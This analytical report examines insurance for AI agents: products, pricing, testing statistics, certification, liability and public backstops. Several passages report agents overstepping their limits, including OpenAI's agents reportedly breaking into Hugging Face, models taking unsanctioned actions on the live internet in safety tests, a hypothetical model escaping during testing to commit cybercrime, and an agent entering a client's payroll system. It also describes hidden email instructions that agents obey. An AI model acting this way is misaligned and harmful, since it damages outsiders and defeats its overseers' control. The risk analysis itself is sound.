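More products are arriving. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a policy for small and medium-sized firms, aimed at losses that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out. *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (Insurance Journal, 2026) covers another new company. Some cover is narrow. The AI wording that AXA XL added to its cyber policy in 2024 applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it would not cover a shop that uses ChatGPT.

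### Cover for missed targets

With Munich Re's product, a company that sells, say, fraud-detection software can promise its customers a certain accuracy, and Munich Re pays if the software falls short, without anyone having to sue. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer first examines how the developer built and updates the model, then uses past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform. The product works best for a model with a long record. The model's quality and stability determine the premium.

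Suppose the software checked 100,000 transactions last year and got 2% of them wrong. Chance alone would move that rate by only about 0.04 percentage points from year to year. If the policy pays when the rate exceeds 2.5%, chance will almost never trigger a payout. The premium mainly covers the risk that conditions change, perhaps because criminals invent a new kind of fraud.

Mosaic had declined to insure the outputs of large language models, but in February 2026 it began selling this kind of cover with Munich Re (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The developer and its customer agree on the accuracy target in advance, according to the Royal Gazette. The new cover may be consistent with Mosaic's earlier refusal, because an insurer can price an error rate without understanding the model, as long as someone can measure the errors.

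Insurance that pays when an agent misses an accuracy target is a poor fit for surprising incidents. Suppose the target is 98% and the agent processes a million invoices. The policy pays if the agent gets only 970,000 right, but not if it gets 999,999 right and publishes the customer database while handling the last one. Munich Re also sells liability cover for discrimination, copyright infringement and false output, which might cover a lawsuit over the leak. But the clients it advertises mostly sell prediction tools, for jobs like approving loans and valuing luxury goods, rather than agents that act on their own.

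### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC, which focuses on agents, launched with a plan to offer a standard, audits and liability insurance together, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and risks to society.

AIUC wrote its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response shows how the standard would apply to an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company responsible for the agent limits it to approved tools, caps the number or value of its transactions, and records each tool use. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

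Schellman, one of the firms that audit against the standard, says an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks and starts with the riskiest agents. BSI says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits the company's policies and controls. A certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says outside firms must repeat tests for harmful and out-of-scope output at least every three months. In August 2026 Lovable became the first platform for coding agents to earn the certificate, which comes with insurance from Lloyd's, according to Stan (2026) in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*.

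*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares AIUC-1 with three other frameworks. AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that requires companies to reach set scores in standardised tests, and AIUC revises it every quarter. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, takes years to revise and does not mention hallucinations (false output presented as fact). The paper discloses that Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC. It also lists drawbacks, such as the burden on companies, and notes that AIUC-1 has no controls for the developer of the underlying model. A certificate is therefore weak evidence about flaws that thousands of agents share.

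AIUC has a conflict of interest because its staff help companies find and fix gaps before the audit, and it can sell more insurance if more agents pass. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says AIUC earns commission on a partner's policies instead of carrying the full risk itself. This weakens the argument, made in the description of the podcast episode *AIUC-1* with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, that the insurance gives the tester a financial stake in getting the answer right. If AIUC earned $20,000 on a policy that later cost its partner $10 million, it would lose some goodwill and perhaps the partner, but not $10 million.

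### Pricing with few claims

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent handles 200,000 customer requests a year (exposure), causes harm once in 100,000 requests (probability), and each harm costs $5,000 (severity). The expected loss is $10,000 a year. The underwriter multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because the customer is a bank, and by 1.25 for the chance that many customers have losses at once. That gives $15,000, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to about $16,700. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses. If the agent actually causes harm once in 20,000 requests, the premium should be about $83,000, so estimating the probability correctly matters far more than fine adjustments for safeguards.

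Severity is probably the easiest number to estimate. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent's defamatory post or bad financial advice costs roughly what an employee's would. To estimate the worst case, they suggest *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible.

Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's revenue, which is a crude guide because a large firm may use one agent to summarise documents while a small one lets agents handle every sale. Trout and colleagues would rather count how often the agents run, much as some motor insurers record how far and how fast a customer drives.

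Underwriters learn about safeguards mostly from questionnaires. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*, written after OpenAI's disclosure, suggests asking what stops an agent from reaching systems outside its task, and how the company finds AI tools that employees use without permission. CSIS reports that Beazley already makes answering structured questions about AI a condition of cover. But the answers describe a company's safeguards on only one day of the year, and some applicants answer wrongly. Questionnaires also tend to establish that a safeguard exists without measuring how well it works. Trout and colleagues compare this to asking whether a car has brakes instead of how quickly it stops.

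Good answers to an insurer's questions can lower premiums substantially. Trout and colleagues cite differences of up to about 40% in nuclear premiums after safety inspections, and discounts of up to 25% for cyber customers with excellent security. These figures don't show whether such incentives reduce harm.

Live monitoring could fill some of the gaps. A model's developer can already see which version a customer uses, whether the customer has switched off a safety filter, and how often an agent takes actions such as moving money. If the customer agreed to share this data with an insurer, the insurer would notice when employees stopped reviewing an agent's payments. This is mostly a proposal for now, and Trout and colleagues expect insurers to depend on frequent, labour-intensive audits first.

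### What 3,000 clean tests can show

The probability of harm is the hardest number to estimate without past claims, but insurers can test the agent instead. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 tests, that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. An underwriter who sees 3,000 clean tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* clean tests, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

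| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Further testing without a failure lowers the bound on losses. If each failure costs $50, 3,000 clean tests put the bound at $50,000 per million tasks, and 30,000 put it at $5,000. The bound is not a best estimate, since an agent that passes 3,000 tests may never fail.

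Tests are much less useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters. The $18,000 premium in the first example assumed a 1% chance each year of a $1 million loss. For an agent that performs a million tasks a year, that is one disaster in 100 million tasks. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million tests without a disaster, whereas the AIUC podcast mentions thousands of simulated attacks.

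The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios with 100 small variations each, and the agent either passes all the variations of a scenario or fails them all. Then the underwriter has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

Passing a test also reveals little about situations the test leaves out. Suppose 1% of the emails an agent reads in real use contain hidden instructions from a criminal, and the agent obeys half of them. It will fail 5,000 times in a million emails, but a test with only honest emails will find none of these failures. A criminal can also keep trying until an attack works and then repeat it against every customer, so the share of attacks that fail in a test may not predict losses.

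Test results depend heavily on how the test is designed. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw OpenAI and Anthropic models take unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, or 8%. Anthropic's own review had found that about one in 23,500 runs was affected. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second. Underwriters may also have no access to the most capable models. The broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS quotes, concluded that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

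### Incidents and lawsuits as data

Insurers can also learn from past harm to others. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes are prominent among them, while companies that merely use AI "barely register".

That record is little help in pricing insurance for a retailer's agent, because deepfakes and copyright disputes have little to do with an agent's mistakes. It is more relevant to a policy like Testudo's, which pays when someone sues, but it is still a better guide to developers' risks than to those of Testudo's intended customers.

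Companies that use AI may be missing from the data because they have had few losses, or because insurers have filed the losses under other names. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's survey, yet it does not make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz says many AI losses appear as cyber, directors' or product liability claims, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. Michael Daum of Allianz calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but hidden claims are hard to count. Insurers could find out fairly cheaply by recording on every claim whether an AI system was involved.

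Public databases, by contrast, include too much. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* lists, as incident 1,697, a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman, which has nothing to do with agents. Public databases also rarely record what an incident cost, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS cites Stanford's AI Index, which tracked 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before. To judge whether the risk rose, an underwriter would also need to know how much the use of AI grew.

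### When the risk changes during the year

A premium that is accurate when a policy starts may be wrong before the policy ends. In the earlier example of a hidden capability, one serious event raised the expected yearly loss from about $1,500 to about $33,000. If the event happens halfway through the policy year, the insurer now expects about $16,500 in losses over the remaining six months but has charged for only about $750.

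An insurer's options before renewal depend on the policy and on local law. Many American states let an insurer cancel a business policy partway through the year only for listed reasons, such as unpaid premiums, fraud or a substantial increase in the risk. A policy may also require the insured company to report important changes.

These rules give insurers more room to respond to some surprises than to others. If a company replaces its agent's model or lets the agent make payments, the risk has changed, and the insurer has a fair argument for new terms. If researchers discover that a widely used model can break out of its confines, the company has changed nothing, and the insurer has only learned of a risk that already existed. The insurer would probably have a weak case for cancelling and would have to wait for renewal.

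AIUC suggests that banks reassess an AI system after any of a broad list of changes, including a new model version, new tools or permissions, a near miss, and "a newly identified capability". This is advice to banks about their own controls, not policy wording. An insurer that copied the list into its contracts would learn about changes much sooner, but customers would struggle to comply. A developer may update a model without a customer noticing, and a small firm can hardly follow every new discovery about what models can do. A company that missed a change might then face a dispute over whether its cover was still valid.

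Repeated testing is more practical. AIUC can add a newly discovered attack to the next quarter's tests, and Trout and colleagues suggest giving companies time to fix a problem before the insurer changes their premium or declines to renew. But a model that changes a week after a test could run for nearly three months before the next one, completing about 240,000 tasks at a rate of 20,000 a week.

The company is most exposed at renewal. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover by changing definitions or application questions, without adding a conspicuous AI exclusion. According to CSIS, Verisk's ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026, before OpenAI's disclosure, that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents. CSIS also mentions advice to check how a policy defines "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might not cover a rogue agent.

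Testudo's policy is *claims-made*, so it covers claims people bring during the policy year. A change at renewal can therefore affect cover for earlier mistakes. Suppose a company's agent gives a customer bad advice in 2026 and the customer sues in 2027. The claim falls under the 2027 policy, and if the insurer has added an exclusion by then, the company may have no cover for a mistake made while it was insured. Claims-made policies often let a company keep the old terms by reporting a likely claim early, but the company can only do this if it knows about the mistake.

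### Limits and exposures

The highest limits for specialist AI cover are around $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is enough for most companies. The average cyber claim at large American companies was $4.4 million, about an eleventh of a $50 million limit. But a $50 million limit would have covered less than a fifth of the $264 million that Target's data breach cost, and about a thirtieth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

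Trout and colleagues think current coverage limits are 10 to 100 times too low for the largest users of agents, and that the policies are expensive and often narrow. They think companies could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards, though AIUC would profit from that.

Low limits make sense for an insurer that fears accumulation. Trout and colleagues recommend reducing that risk by excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because three developers account for more than 80% of the models that businesses use. The exclusion would allow insurers to offer higher limits, but it could remove much of what customers want to insure, since mistakes such as an agent inventing a refund policy usually start in the model. Trout and colleagues accept that the wording must be narrow, and that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell the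 model's failure from the customer's.

AI developers are short of cover too. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times article that CSIS cites. Anthropic has agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model developers.

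OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover their business customers for intellectual property claims, but not for claims over injuries, defamation or the actions of an autonomous agent. Customers are therefore protected against a risk with a long record of lawsuits, but have the least protection where insurers have almost no data.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for future claims and buy reinsurance for part of the risk, but any loss that isn't reinsured stays with the business. If a developer's captive paid a $500 million claim without reinsurance, the developer's shareholders would bear the whole cost.

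## Does underwriting make the insured safer?

Specialist insurers already make some companies test their agents and limit what the agents can do. People have long disagreed about whether conditions like these reduce harm. Insurance gives buyers less reason to be careful (moral hazard), so an insurer has to prevent some accidents just to leave the public no worse off than it would be without insurance.

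Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which the Cato Institute published in condensed form. They argue that insurers can do some of the work of safety regulators, sometimes better. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money whenever an accident is prevented. An insurer that knows a cheap way to prevent accidents can also require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers. And insurers see claims from thousands of policyholders, while a court sees only the cases people bring.

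Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort what insurers do into seven categories, which include contract design and the handling of claims. These are the tools that matter most for preventing harm:

| Tool | Example from older insurance | Possible use with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based premiums | A discount, often 20%, for cars with a Lojack anti-theft transmitter | A lower price if an employee approves large payments |
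| Deductibles | The driver pays the first part of each repair | The company pays the first $50,000 of any leak |
| Inspections | Engineers check how a landfill stores its waste | Testers try to make the agent misbehave |
| Conditions of cover | Cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication | The agent may read customer records but not copy them |
| Safety research | Car insurers pay for crash tests | Insurers pay for shared tests of agents |
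| Lobbying | Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags | Insurers campaign for laws on reporting incidents |

The insurance discount for Lojack, a hidden transmitter used to track stolen cars, shows how an insurer might make people safer than they would be with no insurance. Thieves can't tell which cars have a transmitter, so each transmitter also protects the neighbours' cars. The owner gains nothing from protecting those cars, but an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer theft claims and can return some of the saving to the owner through the discount.

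Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagree, arguing in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of these tools only limit the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A company with a $50,000 deductible is in effect uninsured for the first $50,000, so it should be as careful about that money as it would be without a policy, but no more careful. Trout thinks this goes too far, because even a small deductible can change behaviour a lot, but agrees with them that competition discourages insurers from spending money to make customers safer. Suppose an insurer spends $5,000 helping a customer restrict its agent's access, which lowers the expected loss from $10,000 a year to $7,000. The insurer needs 20 months to earn its money back, but the policy lasts only 12. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now-safer customer a lower price.

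### When the safety effect outweighs moral hazard

Trout's 2025 article tries to work out when each side is right. Trout works at AIUC, which would profit from more AI insurance. The article's model starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. Moral hazard then makes the firm less careful, and the insurer's efforts make it more careful. If the firm would already have been as careful as it should be, those efforts can at best offset the moral hazard. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if the firm would have been too careless without it.

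The standard example is a firm that is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, which lawyers call *judgment-proof*. Suppose a company with $100 million of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance. Society gains $5 million a year on average from the safeguard. The company's own gain depends on its insurance (the figures are illustrative):

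| The company's position | Its yearly gain from the safeguard | Buys it for $2 million a year? | Buys it for $300,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, but rich enough to pay $1 billion | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $100 million | $500,000 | No | Yes |
| Fully insured, at a premium that reflects the safeguard | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Fully insured, at a premium that ignores the safeguard | Nothing | No | No |

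Insurance makes the poor company as careful as a rich one if the insurer can see the safeguard and lower the premium for it. If the insurer can't, the company is less careful than it would be without insurance. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of the last two rows describes real insurers.

The poor company also has little reason to buy the policy. The fair premium would be $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it has. So Trout thinks the law would have to require the cover.

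Trout lists other reasons why firms take too little care. A firm that pays for safety research may see its rivals copy the results. It may expect a government bailout, or its founders may be too optimistic about rare disasters. These problems are worst when the victims are outsiders, who can't respond as customers can by taking their business elsewhere. So Trout expects insurance to help most with large, rare accidents that harm outsiders. Research on pollution fits this fairly well. Cover for frequent, minor pollution has sometimes led firms to pollute more, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer.

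One of Trout's examples of such an accident is an AI model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes from other people's servers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. The harm was far below Trout's $100 million threshold for a catastrophe, but the victim was an outsider with no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Did cyber insurance reduce attacks?

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which security measures worked, and then reward customers for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the market grew but insurers did neither. Most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may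 pay the same as before (see the last row of the table).

Insurers have influenced which security controls companies use. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication standard. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' group, says the evidence suggests that insurers affect their customers' security.

The evidence on whether individual controls reduce losses is patchy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, in a study by the broker Marsh, companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were six times less likely to suffer a breach. Multi-factor authentication helped only if it protected every route to sensitive data, and companies that used it that way were just 1.4 times less likely to suffer damage from an attack. According to the minutes of a regulators' meeting, published by the NAIC (2024), one study found that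 multi-factor authentication prevented 99% of break-ins to individual accounts, but another, which used Marsh's questionnaires, found that it reduced claims less than any of ten other controls.

Both findings could be true. If stolen passwords cause 15% of claims, a control that stops 99% of password theft will reduce claims by only about 15%. A company may also truthfully tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten a few old accounts, and an attacker needs only one. Marsh's later work is consistent with this. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that most companies now have the basic controls and differ in how well they run them. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely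 to have a serious one.

These are correlations, and the companies that rehearse probably do other things well too. They also don't show whether insurance made anyone safer. Showing that would require comparing similar companies with and without insurance. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* notes that earlier research reached mixed conclusions on whether insured firms put more or less effort into prevention. The fall in loss ratios after 2021 isn't enough to show that companies became safer either, because when premiums rise by 130%, the loss ratio falls by more than half even if companies suffer the same attacks as before.

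A study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which the NAIC minutes also mention, found that revenue and industry predict claims better than any technical measure. The best technical measure was how quickly a company installs security updates. So an insurer can make money with crude pricing based only on revenue and industry. But no company will shrink or change industry to be safer, so premiums set this way don't give it a reason to reduce its risk.

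In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect the same failure with AI, or a worse one. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and it can be impossible to tell whether AI played a part in an attack. Few insurers employ people who could audit an agent, and brokers press insurers to keep their checks light. Even an insurer with the staff wouldn't know what to require, because there is little agreement on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count. They would rather have the government require reporting and testing than wait for insurers.

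Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on a few controls that every customer must have. Trout also argues that a crude premium based on how much a company uses its agents discourages reckless expansion, because doubling the use doubles the premium. That seems right, but a careful company and a careless one would still pay the same if they used their agents equally.

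Insurers' ability to impose strict conditions also depends on the state of the market. Cyber insurers could do so during the ransomware wave because cover was scarce. In the soft market of 2026, an underwriter who insisted on an intrusive test of a customer's agents would probably have lost the customer.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best example for the other side is American nuclear power. In the 1950s utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not sell enough of it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance and made that insurance pay for an accident even if a supplier had caused it. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company to sue. The act also caps what the industry can owe. Today the money comes in layers:

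| Layer | Who pays | Roughly how much |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) | $500 million per site |
| Second | The operators of all reactors, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from some 95 reactors |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed in advance |

The second layer gives each operator a financial stake in the safety of the others. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

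In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Utilities feared that one more accident would end the industry, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose plant inspection teams include engineers from other utilities. They also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which became Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL insures the plants, while American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) covers harm to others. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A badly run plant is therefore accountable to other utilities, which would share the cost of its accidents and can raise its premiums.

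ANI also inspects plants. It employs nuclear engineers and gives each site a rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the government regulator's findings and with an INPO safety index. So nuclear insurers, unlike most cyber insurers, can apparently tell safer customers from more dangerous ones.

Serious safety incidents have since become more than ten times rarer, while each plant produces more power. Trout credits insurers with much of this improvement. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after 1979 and can shut a plant down, which is a much bigger threat than a surcharge. Every reactor must be insured, so there are no uninsured ones to compare. The safest conclusion is that insurers can strengthen a system that also has a strict regulator and frightened operators, but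 there is no evidence that they could have replaced either.

Even here insurers stayed cautious. After inflation, the most that ANI will cover has hardly grown since 1957.

### Deployers and developers

A retailer that uses an agent can't retrain the model, but it can restrict what the agent does, for example by keeping it off the open internet. Such limits are well suited to surprising incidents because they help even if the model has a flaw that nobody has found yet. An insurer can also add a new requirement at the next renewal, which is much faster than passing a law.

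There seems to be plenty of room for improvement. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. They use the figures to show how hard AI is to secure. But access controls are a fairly ordinary precaution, and an insurer could ask for them without solving any deep problem in AI safety. (It would help to know how many of the companies *without* a breach lacked them too.)

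Most of these policies are small, which limits what an insurer can justify spending on inspections. The policy with the $18,000 premium had an expected loss of $10,000. A proper inspection that cost $10,000 and halved that loss would save the insurer only $5,000, so it would send a questionnaire instead. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. For ordinary companies, useful checks will have to be cheap, such as an automatic scan or a certificate that many insurers accept.

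Deployers' insurance does little to improve the model itself. An insurer could charge more for agents that run on a model with a bad record. If 1,000 customers each paid an extra $2,000 a year, they could save a total of $2 million a year by switching models, which would give the developer some reason to fix the problem. But insurers would need to know which model is worse, and $2 million is a weak incentive for a large AI company.

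Developers know far more about a model than any insurer does, and they can retrain it, delay its release or test it somewhere more secure. Hugging Face's insurer could have made the company improve its defences, but only OpenAI could have stopped its test when the first warning came.

Several of Trout's reasons for carelessness apply to developers. They are racing one another for a huge market, and each would prefer that someone else pay for safety research. If one of them caused an AI version of Three Mile Island, all of them would suffer, which also tempts each to rely on the others' caution. Finally, Noema points out that once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets worse.

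Insurance probably won't work without liability behind it, the Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). If a court would never make a developer pay for what its agents do, a policy against such claims should cost almost nothing and would give the developer no reason to be careful. Developers' contracts cap what they owe to customers, but the caps don't bind people who never signed them. The law on what those people can recover is therefore more important than any detail of the policy.

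### A compulsory mutual for developers

Trout proposes requiring only the few companies that build the most advanced models to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude risks insurers usually avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from AI agents in widespread use. The insurer would need a strong financial rating, and it could not be a captive (an insurer the developer owns), because a captive would not provide an outside check on the developer.

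No such policy is on sale. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, but Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches that amount. Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, as the utilities did. If they refuse, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool like ANI, though the pool would probably charge more than a mutual.

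The main attraction is the size of the policy, because an insurer that collects $150 million from one customer can spend $5 million testing that customer's models, which no insurer would do for a retailer. It would also have to look for dangers in advance, because it couldn't wait to learn from a few small claims. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well once they have thought of them, but badly when they haven't. In the earlier example of a hidden capability, thinking of the danger would raise the insurer's prior from zero to a small positive number.

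A broader requirement could easily do harm. Suppose every company that uses AI had to buy $100 million of cover from any insurer it liked. Most would look for the cheapest policy, and insurers that wanted market share and claims data would compete to provide it. The price would be too low to discourage risk-taking, and nobody would pay for inspections. The policies would probably also exclude the worst disasters. Companies could show the authorities that they were insured, but they would have slightly less reason to be careful.

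Trout's narrower version has problems too. About 95 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident. A mutual of five AI developers would spread a loss much less, and a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by showing their plants to one another, but AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They might go easy on each other's models in the hope of the same treatment, or refuse to share the information needed for peer inspection. The mutual also could not simply expel a reckless member, because American law does not let insurers organise a boycott.

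A single insurer for the whole industry might even prefer low standards. Where a victim has to prove negligence, courts tend to compare the company with the rest of its industry. If one developer invents a better safeguard, the others may look negligent, and the shared insurer would have to pay. Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless, so that the insurer could save money only by preventing harm. That would be a large change to the law, and the proposal depends on it more than on whether the insurer is a mutual or a pool.

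Trout also acknowledges the concern that private inspectors could leave the government with no reason to build its own expertise. This concern seems serious, since nuclear insurers always worked alongside a powerful regulator.

### A federal backstop and licensed verifiers

A mutual with $2 billion could not pay for a $30 billion disaster. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb, but not to put it in place until there are enough data to design it well. It prefers the Price-Anderson nuclear programme to the terrorism insurance programme as a template, so that the industry pays before the government does. Trout and colleagues sketch a version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

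Suppose the fund is $20 billion, five developers share it equally, and a flaw in one model causes $30 billion of insured losses. Private insurers would pay $500 million, each developer would pay $4 billion, and the government would pay the remaining $9.5 billion. Each developer would have a strong reason to worry about the other four, at least until losses reached $20.5 billion, after which further harm would cost the industry nothing.

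Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a promise to pay for disasters can make companies less careful long before a disaster happens, and that carelessness does harm even in years when the government pays nothing. The better defence of the backstop is that companies may expect a rescue anyway. Governments rarely refuse to help after a catastrophe, and an explicit scheme can at least charge for the promise and make the industry pay first. How well this works depends on how the charge is set. Trout notes that Price-Anderson and the terrorism programme both use roughly flat rates, so a reckless company pays about as much as a careful one.

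Congress would also have to define the event. CSIS cites the years of litigation over whether NotPetya was an act of war, and asks for a clear definition of the model failure, a minimum total loss and a named official to certify the event. This will be especially difficult for surprising incidents, because a definition written beforehand may not fit an agent that does something nobody had imagined.

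CSIS also proposes that governments license *independent verification organisations*, expert bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards. This would reduce the information asymmetry between insurers and their customers. The idea comes from Fathom, a non-profit that also paid for the CSIS report. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that allows up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial from July 2027. A draft bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier and repeat the check every six months.

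The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks chose and paid credit rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and shopped around for the most generous one. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio bills forbid verifiers' staff to work for the companies they check or own shares in them. These rules deal with bribery better than with shopping around, because a verifier with no shares in a developer still wants to be hired again in six months. It would be safer if the regulator or the insurer picked the verifier, since the insurer loses money when a bad system passes.

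The insurer's incentive to prevent harm also depends on what a company gains by passing verification. Under a bill that was still in committee in Ohio in August, a verified company would be presumed not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had acted badly on purpose, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk. Suppose victims would normally recover $800,000 of every $1 million of harm, and the presumption cuts that to $100,000. The company's insurer would then have an eighth as much to gain from preventing the harm. CSIS says verification would supplement the insurer's own checks, but the Ohio bill would give the insurer much less reason to make them. Connecticut's law should weaken the insurer's incentive less. It gives a verified company evidence to use in court, but a victim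 can still win by showing that the company was careless.

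## Does insurance give firms a reason to hide incidents?

An insurer can only price or prevent the incidents it hears about, and it usually relies on its customers to report them. Under *experience rating*, it bases each customer's premium on that customer's own record of incidents or claims. A customer can therefore keep its premium down just as much by hiding an incident as by preventing one.

### A near miss before renewal

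Suppose a logistics company pays $200,000 a year for $5 million of cover. Shortly before renewal, its agent gets into a client's payroll system, and an engineer shuts the agent down before it does any harm. If the company tells its insurer, the premium will rise to $500,000. If it says nothing, the insurer may later discover the omission and refuse to pay a claim. The company sees a 5% chance of a $5 million claim in the coming year, and a 20% chance that the insurer would then find out about the near miss. (The figures are illustrative.)

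| Choice | Expected cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Disclose | $500,000 − $200,000 = $300,000 |
| Hide | 5% × 20% × $5 million = $50,000 |

A company that bases its decision on these numbers would hide the near miss. Hiding and disclosing cost the same when disclosure raises the premium by $50,000, so the company would disclose if the insurer had promised to raise the premium by no more than $20,000.

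Stricter investigation of claims would not change the decision. Even if the insurer were certain to find out about the incident, hiding it would cost the company $250,000 on average, because the company loses money only if it has a claim. That is still less than the $300,000 it would certainly pay if it reported the incident.

The company may have other reasons to disclose. An uninsured $5 million loss might bankrupt it, its managers may not want to deceive anyone, and the client might talk about the incident anyway. The premium increase would probably also be smaller in the soft market of 2026, because the company could threaten to switch insurers.

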